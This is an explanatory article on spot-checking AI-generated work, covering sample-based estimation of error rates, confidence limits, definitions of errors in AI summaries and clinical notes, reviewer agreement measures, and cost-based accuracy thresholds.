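# Spot-checking AI-generated work: estimating error rates from samples and setting accuracy thresholds

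## What a spot-check can and cannot show

A spot-check is a review of some of a process's outputs in order to judge all of them. An auditor who pulls forty invoices out of ten thousand is making a spot-check, and so is a manager who reads a handful of the documents an AI system wrote overnight. The statistics behind the practice, called sampling inspection, were developed about a century ago for factory goods, but they apply equally well to text, code and records. They support weaker conclusions than people tend to draw when they read a few outputs and approve the rest.

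### From factory lots to AI text

Harold Dodge, who worked in quality assurance at Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how many items an inspector has to examine when material arrives in bulk. He and his colleague Harry Romig had worked out sampling tables by 1927, according to the historical *Introduction* to an online statistics textbook. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) used probability theory to work out how a buyer could keep out defective batches at the least inspection expense. During the Second World War, the US military applied the method to bullets. *Test Product for Acceptability*, a page from the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, explains that testing every bullet would leave none to ship, but without any testing, duds might be discovered in battle.

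Reading a summary does not use it up, so the reason to check only a sample of AI output is to save the reader's time. Fahn and Li, writing about how firms should reorganise around AI, observe that line-by-line review made sense when humans wrote code at human speed but no longer scales. Reading time is also harder to reduce than it looks. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares the work to supervising a very fast and polished intern, who hands over good and bad work in the same confident voice, with few clues about which parts need scrutiny.

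Many people respond by checking some of the time. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a survey of 1,012 employed US adults in December 2025, reports that 40% review AI output every time before using it and 25% do so most of the time. Another 17% review it only when something seems off, and 18% usually trust it as it is. These figures are rough, because Resume Now sells résumé software and 59% of respondents had not yet used AI tools for work, so some may have had nothing to review. If Feigh is right, the 17% who wait until something seems off will often miss errors, because wrong output often seems fine.

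### The vocabulary, with an example

Suppose a company receives 5,000 customer complaints and a language model summarizes each one. Managers will act on the summaries without reading the complaints, and the company wants no more than 2% of the summaries to be materially wrong. An employee draws 200 summaries at random, compares each with the original complaint, and finds that 3 are materially wrong.

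The *population* is all the outputs that the conclusion has to cover, here the 5,000 summaries. It should be stated because people tend to apply conclusions more widely than the sample supports. If the company also means to rely on next month's summaries, perhaps from a newer model, those belong to the population too, but they had no chance of being selected in a sample from this month's batch.

The *sample* is the 200 summaries that the employee reviewed. It is a *random sample* because every summary had a known chance of selection, in this case 1 in 25. The *unit* is what the reviewer counts as right or wrong. Here it is a whole summary, but it could also be a sentence or a single claim. The choice affects the error rate. If one of a summary's ten claims is false, the reviewer counts one wrong unit out of one when the unit is a summary, or one out of ten when the unit is a claim.

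The *error rate* is the share of units in the population that contain an error, under a definition the company fixed beforehand. Nobody in the example knows this rate, but the employee's sample gives an estimate of 3 in 200, or 1.5%. The *threshold* is the highest error rate the company will accept for this use, which is 2% here.

### Estimating, accepting and repairing

A company that checks 200 of its 5,000 AI-generated summaries may want to learn how many of the 5,000 are wrong, decide whether to release the batch, or find and correct the wrong summaries. People often expect one check to do all three. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues study the same problem in the labelled examples that developers use to train and test machine-learning systems. They report that project teams usually inspect only a subset of the examples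 and choose its size mostly without justification.

A random sample is the right tool for estimating the error rate, but the estimate varies by chance even when the employee does the check properly. If exactly 75 of the 5,000 summaries are wrong, the true rate is 1.5%, yet a random sample of 200 would contain exactly 3 wrong summaries less than a quarter of the time. About one sample in twenty would contain none, and about one in thirteen would contain six or more, which the employee would report as an error rate of 3% or higher.

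Deciding whether to accept the batch can take less reading than estimating its error rate, because the company needs only a yes or a no. Klie and colleagues show that acceptance sampling, a rule that passes or fails a whole batch by the number of errors in a sample, can need up to 50% fewer checks with the same statistical guarantees. The company has to design the rule around the risks of releasing a bad batch and rejecting a good one. An error rate of 1.5% in the sample is not enough to show that the whole batch is below the 2% limit. If 150 of the 5,000 summaries were wrong, a rate of 3%, a random 200 would still contain three errors or fewer about one time in seven.

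A spot-check is a poor way to fix errors. Someone who reads a random 4% of the outputs can expect to find about 4% of the errors, and fewer if they miss some. If 75 of the 5,000 summaries are wrong, the employee can expect to find and correct about 3, leaving about 72 among the 4,800 unread summaries. This lowers the error rate from 1.5% to 1.44%. To find half of the errors this way, the employee would have to read about half of the summaries.

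Dodge and Romig's system used samples to choose which lots to repair and full inspection to repair them. According to the *Introduction*, when a sample contained too many defective items, inspectors checked the entire lot and removed the defective ones.

A small sample can help indirectly with repair. If the three wrong summaries all misreport a refund, for example, the company can look for the cause, change the model's instructions and run the whole batch again. This works only if the errors have a common cause that three cases are enough to reveal. A reviewer can also check the summaries that seem most likely to be wrong, which will usually turn up more errors per hour than a random draw. But the share of errors among those summaries can't be used to estimate the share among all of them.

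### Twenty outputs read, none wrong

The most common spot-check is informal. Someone reads twenty outputs, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the rest are fine. One way to judge how much this check shows is to assume various true error rates and calculate how often each would produce a sample of twenty with no errors.

| True error rate | Wrong summaries among 5,000 | Chance that a random 20 are all correct |
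|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 82% |
| 2% | 100 | 67% |
| 5% | 250 | 36% |
| 10% | 500 | 12% |
| 14% | 700 | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1% |

Finding no errors in a sample of twenty outputs is good evidence against an error rate of 20%, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 5%, since more than a third of such samples would contain no errors at that rate. The usual convention rules out an error rate only if fewer than 5% of samples would be error-free at that rate. By this standard, twenty correct outputs are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 14%. This is the *upper confidence limit*, the highest error rate that the sample does not rule out at the chosen confidence level, here 95%.

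Similarly, a surgeon whose first patients all come through a new operation unharmed has not shown that it is safe. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article addressed mainly to surgeons, revives a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley titled "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" It recommends looking at the range between zero and the upper limit.

Such a range is a *confidence interval*, and it is easy to misinterpret. The usual 95% describes the method that produces the range. If many people drew random samples from the same population and computed intervals in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Decision Science News illustrates this with a simulation that uses known true rates of one, two and three in a thousand. With a 95% method, about 95% of the upper limits should land above the true rate. Outside a simulation,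 the true rate is unknown, so nobody can tell whether their own upper limit is above it.

To say that the true error rate has a 95% probability of lying inside a particular 95% confidence interval, a company must also consider how plausible the various rates were before it checked any outputs. If a model that has produced accurate summaries for a year and a model that nobody has tried before each produce twenty summaries without an error, it would be odd to believe the same thing about both afterwards. The 95% also doesn't mean that 95% of the outputs are right.

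The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual error rate. A manager who found no errors in a sample of twenty and hired enough staff to correct 700 summaries would probably be wasting money. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that adopting the 95% limit to be conservative may backfire when people use it in further predictions or decisions. They prefer a Bayesian approach, in which the analyst states openly what was known beforehand and combines it with the sample. Someone then has to defend the starting belief. The upper limit is still the right number for a company that wants to know only whether the evidence rules out a bad batch.

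### Sampling error and bias

*Sampling error* is the difference between the sample and the population that arises because chance decided which outputs were checked. It shrinks as the sample grows, but halving its typical size takes about four times as many outputs. *Bias* is an error that pushes the result in the same direction every time. It comes from a poor way of choosing outputs or from a poor reviewer, and checking more outputs does not reduce it.

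First, a larger sample does not correct for biased selection. Suppose that 4,000 of the complaints are short and 1,000 are long, and that the model does worse on the long ones, so that 40 of the short summaries and 35 of the long ones are wrong. The total is again 75, or 1.5%. An employee in a hurry samples only from the short complaints. With 200 summaries, the estimate will scatter around 1%. With 2,000, it will be close to 1%, and the confidence interval will be narrower. If the employee reads all 4,000, the estimate will be exactly 1%, although the error rate across all the complaints is 1.5%.

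Surveys of people have the same problem. If a questionnaire about AI is open to anyone, the people who answer may well be those with the most to say about it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) therefore used a panel that a polling firm had recruited by sampling home addresses, which reduces this self-selection. Its 1,106 respondents are a better guide to American workers than a much larger group of volunteers might be.

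The reviewer can bias the result just as badly. If 150 of the 5,000 summaries are wrong and the employee notices only two of every three errors, the measured rate will approach 2% as the sample grows, and the batch will appear to just meet the company's limit even though its true rate is 3%. Reading all 5,000 summaries would not help, because the employee would report 100 errors and miss the other 50. Reviewers of AI text may also get worse under pressure. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) suggests that expert reviewers may resign, and that the more junior colleagues who replace them may be readier to trust the output and sign it off quickly. The confidence interval does not account for missed errors, because it is calculated only from the number of outputs read and the number marked wrong. After checking a few hundred outputs, a company may therefore learn more by having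 a second person recheck them than by reading new ones.

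## Deciding what counts as an error

A second person can recheck a reviewer's work only if both define an error the same way. In the complaints example, the employee found 3 materially wrong summaries among 200. Suppose another 5 leave out the customer's request for a call back, and another 12 describe a disappointed customer as angry. The error rate is 1.5% if the company counts only the first group, 4% if it adds the second, and 10% if it counts all three. Only the first rate is below the 2% limit. The company should choose its definition before anyone starts reading, because someone who chooses afterwards already knows which definition lets the batch pass.

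### Errors per claim and errors per document

Accuracy figures often count claims or sentences, while the people who use the output rely on whole documents. If each claim has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and an error in one claim makes an error in the next no more likely, then a document with *m* claims is free of errors with probability (1 − p)^m. The share of documents with at least one error is

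1 − (1 − p)^m

At an error rate of 1% per claim, about 10% of documents with 10 claims contain at least one error, as do 33% of documents with 40 claims and 63% of documents with 100. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for a system that gets a third of its 40-claim documents wrong. By the same formula, if each complaint summary contains ten claims, the company needs an error rate of about 0.2% per claim to keep wrong summaries below 2%.

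Real errors often come in groups, though. A model that confuses the customer with the shop in its first sentence may get every later claim wrong as well. Suppose 1,000 documents contain 40 claims each, and 400 of the 40,000 claims (1%) are wrong. If no document has more than one wrong claim, 400 documents contain an error. If the errors are independent, about 331 do. If they come ten to a document, only 40 do. The rate per claim is the same in all three cases, so you can't convert it into a rate per document without knowing how the errors are grouped. Counting the documents that contain errors is safer. Klie and colleagues advise choosing a unit large enough to keep dependent errors together, such as a whole image instead of each object marked in it. Grouping also affects how much we can learn from a sample of claims.

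In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors checked 450 clinical notes sentence by sentence against transcripts of the consultations. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had written almost all of the notes. Of their 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning a statement with no support in the transcript. At about 29 sentences per note, the formula gives an error in 35% of notes. But 54 of the 191 hallucinations came from 25 notes, in an experiment with a prompt that made the model extract a list of facts first. Even if each of the other 137 was in a different note, only 162 notes (36%) could have had one. Some of those other notes probably had more than one, so the true share is likely lower than 35%.

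The doctors also found that the notes had omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%. Each note had an average of 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which are nearly four times as long as the notes. All the researchers worked for a company that sells such software, and the model is old, so these numbers are more useful for showing how the counting method affects the result than for judging current AI.

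Published error rates differ partly because studies use different units, such as sentences or whole notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate reported by Asgari and colleagues, and would be very different if calculated per note.

### Strict and lenient marking

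Reviewers who agree on the unit can still disagree about how serious a problem has to be before they count it as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much this matters for AI scribes, which draft a clinician's note from a consultation. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated encounters and scripts the researchers wrote, so no real patients were involved.

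A language model, Claude Opus 5, then went through every note twelve times, mostly looking for one kind of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Two models from different companies reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if they had any defensible reason to, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Two of the scribes had recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another note, a scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible.

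The count of 618 is less reliable than the count of notes, because several passes could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The 31.3% also depends on the test conditions. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented the invented names, sexes and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate ranged from 21% to 42% across the three products, but the products received the consultations in different ways, so this isn't a fair ranking.

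Fox and colleagues next had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a more lenient instruction. They told it to uphold an error, even a minor or arguable one, if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record. The notes, the transcripts and the model's settings stayed the same.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
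|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a third settling splits | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The change of instruction turned 902 rejections into errors and reversed none of the errors already upheld. It made the most difference for text under the wrong heading, which the original panel upheld as an error 4.3% of the time and the lenient reviewer 88.5% of the time. The jump from 9.3% to 79.0% is in the share of proposed errors upheld, so it doesn't mean that the scribes made eight times as many mistakes. But a vendor could defend reporting that either 28% or 97% of these notes had an error. Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation tools commercially, don't regard either figure as the true rate. A buyer who is given an error rate should ask to see the instruction used to produce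 it.

Two clinicians checked small samples without knowing which errors the models had upheld. One, an author of the study, agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors, or 95%, with an interval from 77% to 99%. The other, who was not involved in the study, agreed with 12 of 12, with an interval from 76% to 100%. The researchers had mixed in 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians called all of those genuine too. This suggests that the clinicians' standard was closer to the lenient one. It may also mean that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. They accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so the checks can't distinguish between these explanations. The checks also don't cover errors that the first model never proposed, or the 7,780 candidates that it set aside as unimportant. Because the two clinicians saw different items, we don't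 know how often they would agree with each other.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), from a company that sells clinical documentation software, reports a similar swing. The study used an AI judge, a language model that marks another system's output, on notes from 100 consultations. When the judge counted everything the transcript did not explicitly state as a hallucination, the average rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable medical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found. In the second test, the judge could also look things up in a medical reference, so the change of rule may not explain the whole drop. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the literal rule is wrong for clinical notes. They have a good case where a doctor needs the note to name a likely diagnosis, but a literal rule makes more sense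 if staff will quote the complaint summaries back to customers in a dispute.

### Omissions and false additions

To find a false addition, a reviewer takes each claim in a summary and looks for support in the complaint. This doesn't catch omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. If a customer reports that a kettle burned her hand and the summary mentions only a faulty kettle, anyone who hasn't seen the complaint will pass the summary. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read the complaint, list the facts that belong in the summary and look for each one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that this procedure helps AI judges too, although they still miss most omissions.

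A person's summary can be an unreliable standard for judging an AI's, even if comparing the two seems quicker. For the companion paper, Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A reviewer who treated such a note as the answer key could mark an AI's note wrong for including something the clinician had forgotten.

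Every summary leaves most things out, so reviewers need a list of what it must include. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. For the complaints, the list might contain the product, the amount in dispute, what the customer is asking for, and any injury or deadline.

The company also has to decide whether a fact's location in the summary matters. In *One note in three*, the models accepted a fact that appeared anywhere in the note, which was why 10 of the 40 rejected omissions the researchers examined were rejected. A doctor who reads only the medication list won't see an allergy recorded under family history. Partly because of such rules, omissions made up only 23% of the errors in that study, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier human audits that Fox and colleagues use for comparison.

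### Severity and borderline cases

Once something counts as an error, a severity grade records how much it matters. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They graded 84 of the 191 hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%) as major. A single hallucination was therefore more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, as the researchers conclude, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have missed most of the major errors.

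If reviewers record every error with its grade, the company can later set separate limits for each grade, or decide that minor errors don't count, without anyone rereading the summaries. The grades need written definitions. In the companion paper, two models that graded the same details without definitions agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much better with written definitions of three grades, although the researchers also changed one of the models and the details being graded. Two clinicians later used the same definitions to grade 32 errors from the scribe study. They matched the models' grades on 25 and were one grade away on the other 7. One clinician leaned towards more serious grades and the other towards milder ones.

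Borderline cases need rulings in advance, and examples usually settle them better than general principles do. Vachhani and colleagues sort claims by how far they go beyond the source. Their scheme accepts direct statements, paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and rejects unsupported claims and contradictions. For the complaints it might look like this:

| Type of claim | Complaint | Summary | Mark |
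|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "You took the money twice." | Duplicate charge | Correct |
| Inference | "You took the money twice. Please sort it out." | Customer wants a refund | Depends on the use |
| Unsupported claim | "You took the money twice." | Second duplicate charge this year | Wrong |
| Contradiction | "I don't want to cancel." | Customer wants to cancel | Wrong |

The inference is harmless if the summary only decides which department gets the complaint. It is riskier if someone will issue refunds based on the summaries, because this customer might have wanted a credit or a replacement. The company has to decide whether to count the inference as an error and write that decision down.

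### Writing and testing a marking guide

These decisions belong in a marking guide, the written rules that every reviewer follows. The guide should also tell reviewers what to do when they can't decide, or one will pass doubtful summaries that another fails. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that human reviewers fill gaps in written rules through training, discussion and unspoken conventions, while a language model depends much more directly on the text. A vague guide that works for experienced colleagues may therefore fail with an AI judge or a new employee.

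Projects usually test a guide with a pilot, which *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes. Several people mark the same documents, the project measures how often they agree, and someone rewrites the rules that caused disagreement. People who join later first mark documents with known answers. Asgari and colleagues let doctors start only after they had correctly answered a questionnaire about the marking process. Two doctors then reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends a pilot whether people or models will do the main work. It also found that explicit rules raised agreement between models and people more than prompting techniques such as giving the model a role.

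The two reviewers should finish marking before they compare notes. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of programmers' sessions with AI coding agents, the second annotator on two of the tasks saw the first annotator's labels and either accepted or overrode them. This saves time but probably produces more agreement than two people would reach working separately.

If only 1.5% of the summaries are wrong, a random pilot of 50 will contain less than one wrong summary on average, so the reviewers will have almost nothing to disagree about. The company can add summaries that look doubtful, or put errors into some good ones, as long as it keeps all of these out of the estimate of the error rate. After revising the guide, the reviewers should try it on summaries they haven't seen, because they will remember the rulings on the old ones. If the guide changes again during the main check, they have to re-mark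 the summaries they have already read.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two reviewers mark the same way, but it is misleading when errors are rare. Two people who each marked 2% of the summaries wrong at random, without reading any, would still agree on about 96% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

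kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The two models that reviewed all 5,898 candidate errors in *One note in three* make a good example:

| | GPT-5.5 upheld | GPT-5.5 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 upheld | 423 | 132 | 555 |
| Claude Opus 5 rejected | 680 | 4,663 | 5,343 |
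| Total | 1,103 | 4,795 | 5,898 |

The models agreed on 423 + 4,663 = 5,086 candidates, or 86.2%. Claude Opus 5 upheld 9.4% of the candidates and GPT-5.5 upheld 18.7%, so by chance they would both uphold 1.8% and both reject 73.6%, for a chance agreement of 75.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.862 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.44, which people usually describe as moderate. In the companion paper, kappa for the severity grades was 0.18 without written definitions and 0.66 with them.

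The disagreements are often more useful than the kappa. GPT-5.5 alone upheld 680 candidates and Claude Opus 5 alone upheld 132, so most of the disagreement came from GPT-5.5 having a lower threshold for calling something an error. Between two human reviewers, this pattern would suggest different standards, which a clearer rule might fix. If the disagreements were split about evenly, carelessness or confusing cases would be more likely.

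Kappa is also unstable when there are few errors. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 complaint summaries and each marks 3 as wrong. If they have 2 of those in common, kappa is 0.66. If they have only 1 in common, it is 0.32, although they still agree on 98% of the summaries. It is better to report the full table, or at least both kappa and percentage agreement, as *SWE-chat* does for its labelling tasks.

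High agreement doesn't show that the marks are right. Klie and colleagues note that widely used datasets contain a significant share of wrong labels despite high agreement between the people who labeled them. The match that Vachhani and colleagues found between their AI judge and human reviewers is even weaker evidence, because two reviewers can have similar average rates while marking different claims. If two employees check the complaint summaries without opening the complaints, they may mark the same few clumsy ones and pass every summary that leaves out an injury, which would give them a kappa of 1.

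## Setting the acceptable error rate

A marking guide lets reviewers count errors consistently, but someone still has to decide how many errors are too many. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes how a radiology department in Copenhagen spent almost a year preparing to use an algorithm that diagnoses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The team asked how often the algorithm was allowed to be wrong only after it misclassified the first patient. An external validation had found an error rate of 13%, so the chance of an error on that patient was about one in eight. But the team had no agreed limit to compare that rate with, and they were surprised by their own scepticism after a single error.

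Setting the threshold after checking the sample also lets the result influence it, as can happen with the definition of an error. A manager who is behind schedule could justify 2%, while one who distrusts the model could justify 1%. The company should write down the threshold and the reasons for it before anyone reads the sample. If the reasons turn out to be wrong, it can change the threshold for the next batch.

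### The break-even rule

The company's 2% limit comes from two costs. Checking a summary against the complaint costs $4 in staff time, which we can call k1. A materially wrong summary that nobody catches costs $200 on average, in wrong refunds and repeat complaints, which we can call k2. If a share *p* of the summaries are wrong, leaving one unchecked costs p × k2 on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when

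p × k2 > k1, or p > k1/k2

Here k1/k2 is 4/200, or 2%. For the whole batch of 5,000, assuming that reviewers catch every error, the costs are:

| True error rate | Wrong summaries | Cost of checking none | Cost of checking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1.5% | 75 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 2% | 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 3% | 150 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

Checking a random half of the summaries is never the cheapest choice. At an error rate of 3%, the checks would cost $10,000 and the errors in the other half would cost $15,000, for a total of $25,000. If the company checks a share *f* of the summaries, the average cost per summary is f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2. This is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest point is at *f* = 0 or *f* = 1, which means checking none of the summaries or all of them.

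The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this the all-or-none rule and applied it to factory parts, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. In one of his examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Each set contained 60 circuits, so testing them all wasted nearly $18 per set. In another example, closer to office work, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, for a break-even rate of 0.05%. Only 0.1% of transactions contained mistakes, but that was twice the break-even rate, so it was cheaper to check every transaction.

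If an uncaught error in a complaint summary cost $40,000 instead of $200, the break-even rate would be 0.01%, or one summary in 10,000. A sample of a few hundred can't show that the rate is that low, so the company would have to check every summary or find another way to prevent the errors.

### Estimating the two costs

The cost of a check is easy to underestimate. One reason is that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but it is less obvious when to stop verifying (Karen Feigh, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). At $40 an hour, a six-minute check costs $4. If the check takes nine minutes instead, it costs $6 and the threshold rises to 3%.

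The cost of an uncaught error is harder to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, accepts Deming's logic but points out that most of this cost is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. A rough range can be enough. If an uncaught error costs between $100 and $400, the threshold is between 4% (at $100) and 1% (at $400). The company can then skip the full check if the error rate is 0.5% and should do it if the rate is 6%, wherever the cost falls in that range.

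The estimated cost of an error should be an average over all errors, including the rare expensive ones. If 99 errors in 100 cost $200 and the other costs $40,000, the average is $598, and the threshold should be about 0.7%. Using only the typical $200 cost would set the threshold at 2%, about three times too high.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a share *s* of them, a full check prevents only s × p × k2 of harm per summary, and the break-even rate becomes k1/(s × k2). For a reviewer who catches two-thirds of errors, the rate is 3% instead of 2%. False alarms raise it further. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the correct summaries and each false alarm costs $10 to sort out, the break-even rate is about 3.4%.

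A worse reviewer justifies a higher threshold because, although the errors do as much harm as before, paying this reviewer to look for them prevents less of it. The error rate this reviewer measures is too low by the same proportion, so, ignoring false alarms, the company can compare it with the original 2% when deciding whether the reviewer should read the rest. But the company needs the true rate to know how much harm the unread summaries will do.

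### When a sample is worth paying for

Even if checking part of a batch is never the cheapest choice, a sample is useful because the company doesn't know *p*. The sample helps it find out whether *p* is above or below the break-even rate.

Suppose the company thinks error rates of 1% and 4% are equally likely. Without knowing the rate, it would check everything, because that costs $20,000 and checking nothing costs $25,000 on average. If it knew the rate, it would check nothing at 1%, which costs $10,000, and everything at 4%, which costs $20,000, for an average of $15,000. Knowing the rate is therefore worth $5,000. A sample of 200 costs $800 and will usually distinguish the two rates, since it should contain about two errors at 1% and eight at 4%.

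But if the company is already confident that the rate is between 3% and 6%, it should start checking, because a sample won't change the decision. The number of errors in a sample that would be enough to place the rate above or below the threshold is a separate, statistical question.

Deming's rule also assumes a stable process, in which the error rate stays steady across batches. SPC for Excel cautions that even a company that does no routine inspection has to check often enough to know the process is still stable. With AI, a new model version or a new kind of complaint can change the error rate from one batch to the next.

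### Comparing AI with people

The break-even rule assumes that the company will use the AI's summaries. If people could write them instead, the company can base the limit on the human error rate. Clinical trials use a similar standard called non-inferiority, in which a new treatment may be worse than the existing one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The company would measure both error rates and require the upper confidence bound for the AI's rate minus the human rate to be below the margin.

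Costs can also determine the margin. If an AI summary costs $2 less than a human one and an uncaught error costs $200, the saving offsets an extra error rate of 2/200, or one percentage point. If people get 1.5% of summaries wrong, the AI may get up to 2.5% wrong before it costs more overall. With a saving of $10, the margin would be five points, so on cost alone, quite poor work can be acceptable if the system is cheap enough.

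A margin picked without such a calculation can be too generous to be useful. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a system for evaluating tenders in which pairs of one person and one AI replaced pairs of human reviewers. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%, which satisfied a requirement to be no worse than before. But the predefined margin was 5%. If that means percentage points, the mixed pairs could have been inconsistent almost 8% of the time and still passed. Inconsistency is also different from error, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong decision.

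The acceptable error rate also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the choice between the average person and the best one depends on the job. In their example, an AI that replaces dermatologists' check-ups for skin cancer should do better than the dermatologists, but one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as good. In an Australian survey, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of dermatologists wanted the AI's error rate to match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard most dermatologists would not meet themselves.

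Whichever comparison the company chooses, it should measure the human error rate instead of assuming it, and use the same marking guide for human and AI work. Fox and colleagues found material discrepancies in all the clinicians' notes they checked, so matching human accuracy may be easier than it sounds and may not be good enough.

### Separate limits by severity

A single limit treats a misspelt product name like a missed injury. If reviewers grade each error, the company can work out a break-even rate for each grade:

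| Grade | Example | Cost if uncaught | Break-even rate with a $4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Disappointed customer described as angry | $20 | 20% |
| Major | Wrong refund amount | $200 | 2% |
| Critical | Injury left out | $40,000 | 0.01% |

These limits can mislead if the company applies them one at a time, because one reading of a summary can catch errors of every grade. In the sample of 200, the employee found 3 materially wrong summaries (1.5%) and 17 with smaller problems (8.5%). If those rates held for the whole batch, both would be below their limits. But the major errors would cost an average of $3.00 per summary and the minor ones $1.70, a total of $4.70, so checking every summary for $4 each would still save money. The company should add up the expected costs when deciding whether to check everything, and keep separate limits for errors it would not accept at any price.

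For some errors, the traditional practice is to check every item instead of a sample. A Western Electric inspection handbook lists requirements so critical that every unit needs checking, such as those where a defective unit could injure someone. Here, that could mean a person reads every complaint that mentions an injury.

Factory buyers often express limits as an acceptance quality limit, or AQL. The current international standard for AQL inspection also covers data and records, according to ANSI's *ISO 2859-1:2026—Sampling for Inspection by AQL*. Baudin's blog defines an AQL as the worst quality that the inspection will pass 95% of the time, so a plan with an AQL of 1% may still pass half of the batches that are 10% defective. An AQL is therefore not a threshold in the sense used here.

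### The auditor's tolerable rate

Financial auditors set a limit on errors before they sample. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of US public companies, covers tests of internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. While planning the test, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate at which staff could have broken the rule without the auditor having to rely on it less. The standard suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants a lot of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if other tests will also provide some.

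Copying these numbers for AI output would be a mistake. According to the standard, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, so the rate of wrong figures is usually lower than the rate of broken rules. Complaint summaries have no such gap, because a materially wrong summary is itself an error in the output. For the accounts themselves, auditors set a separate limit in money, called *tolerable misstatement*, which could suit a company whose summaries contain refund amounts.

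The auditors accept a higher error rate when another check is likely to reveal the problem, and this reasoning is more useful than their percentages. If customer service staff look at the original complaint before they pay a refund, and this catches three of every four wrong summaries at little cost, the average cost of an error falls from $200 to $50 and the break-even rate rises to 8%. The company should test whether staff catch that many, because they may stop opening the complaints once they trust the summaries.

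AS 2315 also tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of what they find, not just its frequency. Discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider investigation than discovering a mistake. Similarly, one summary that invents a legal threat might justify stopping a batch whose error rate is well within the limit.

### Legal duties without a number

Laws may require accuracy without defining how much is enough. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. High-risk uses include some in education, law enforcement and public services, so an ordinary complaint summarizer would probably fall outside the rule.

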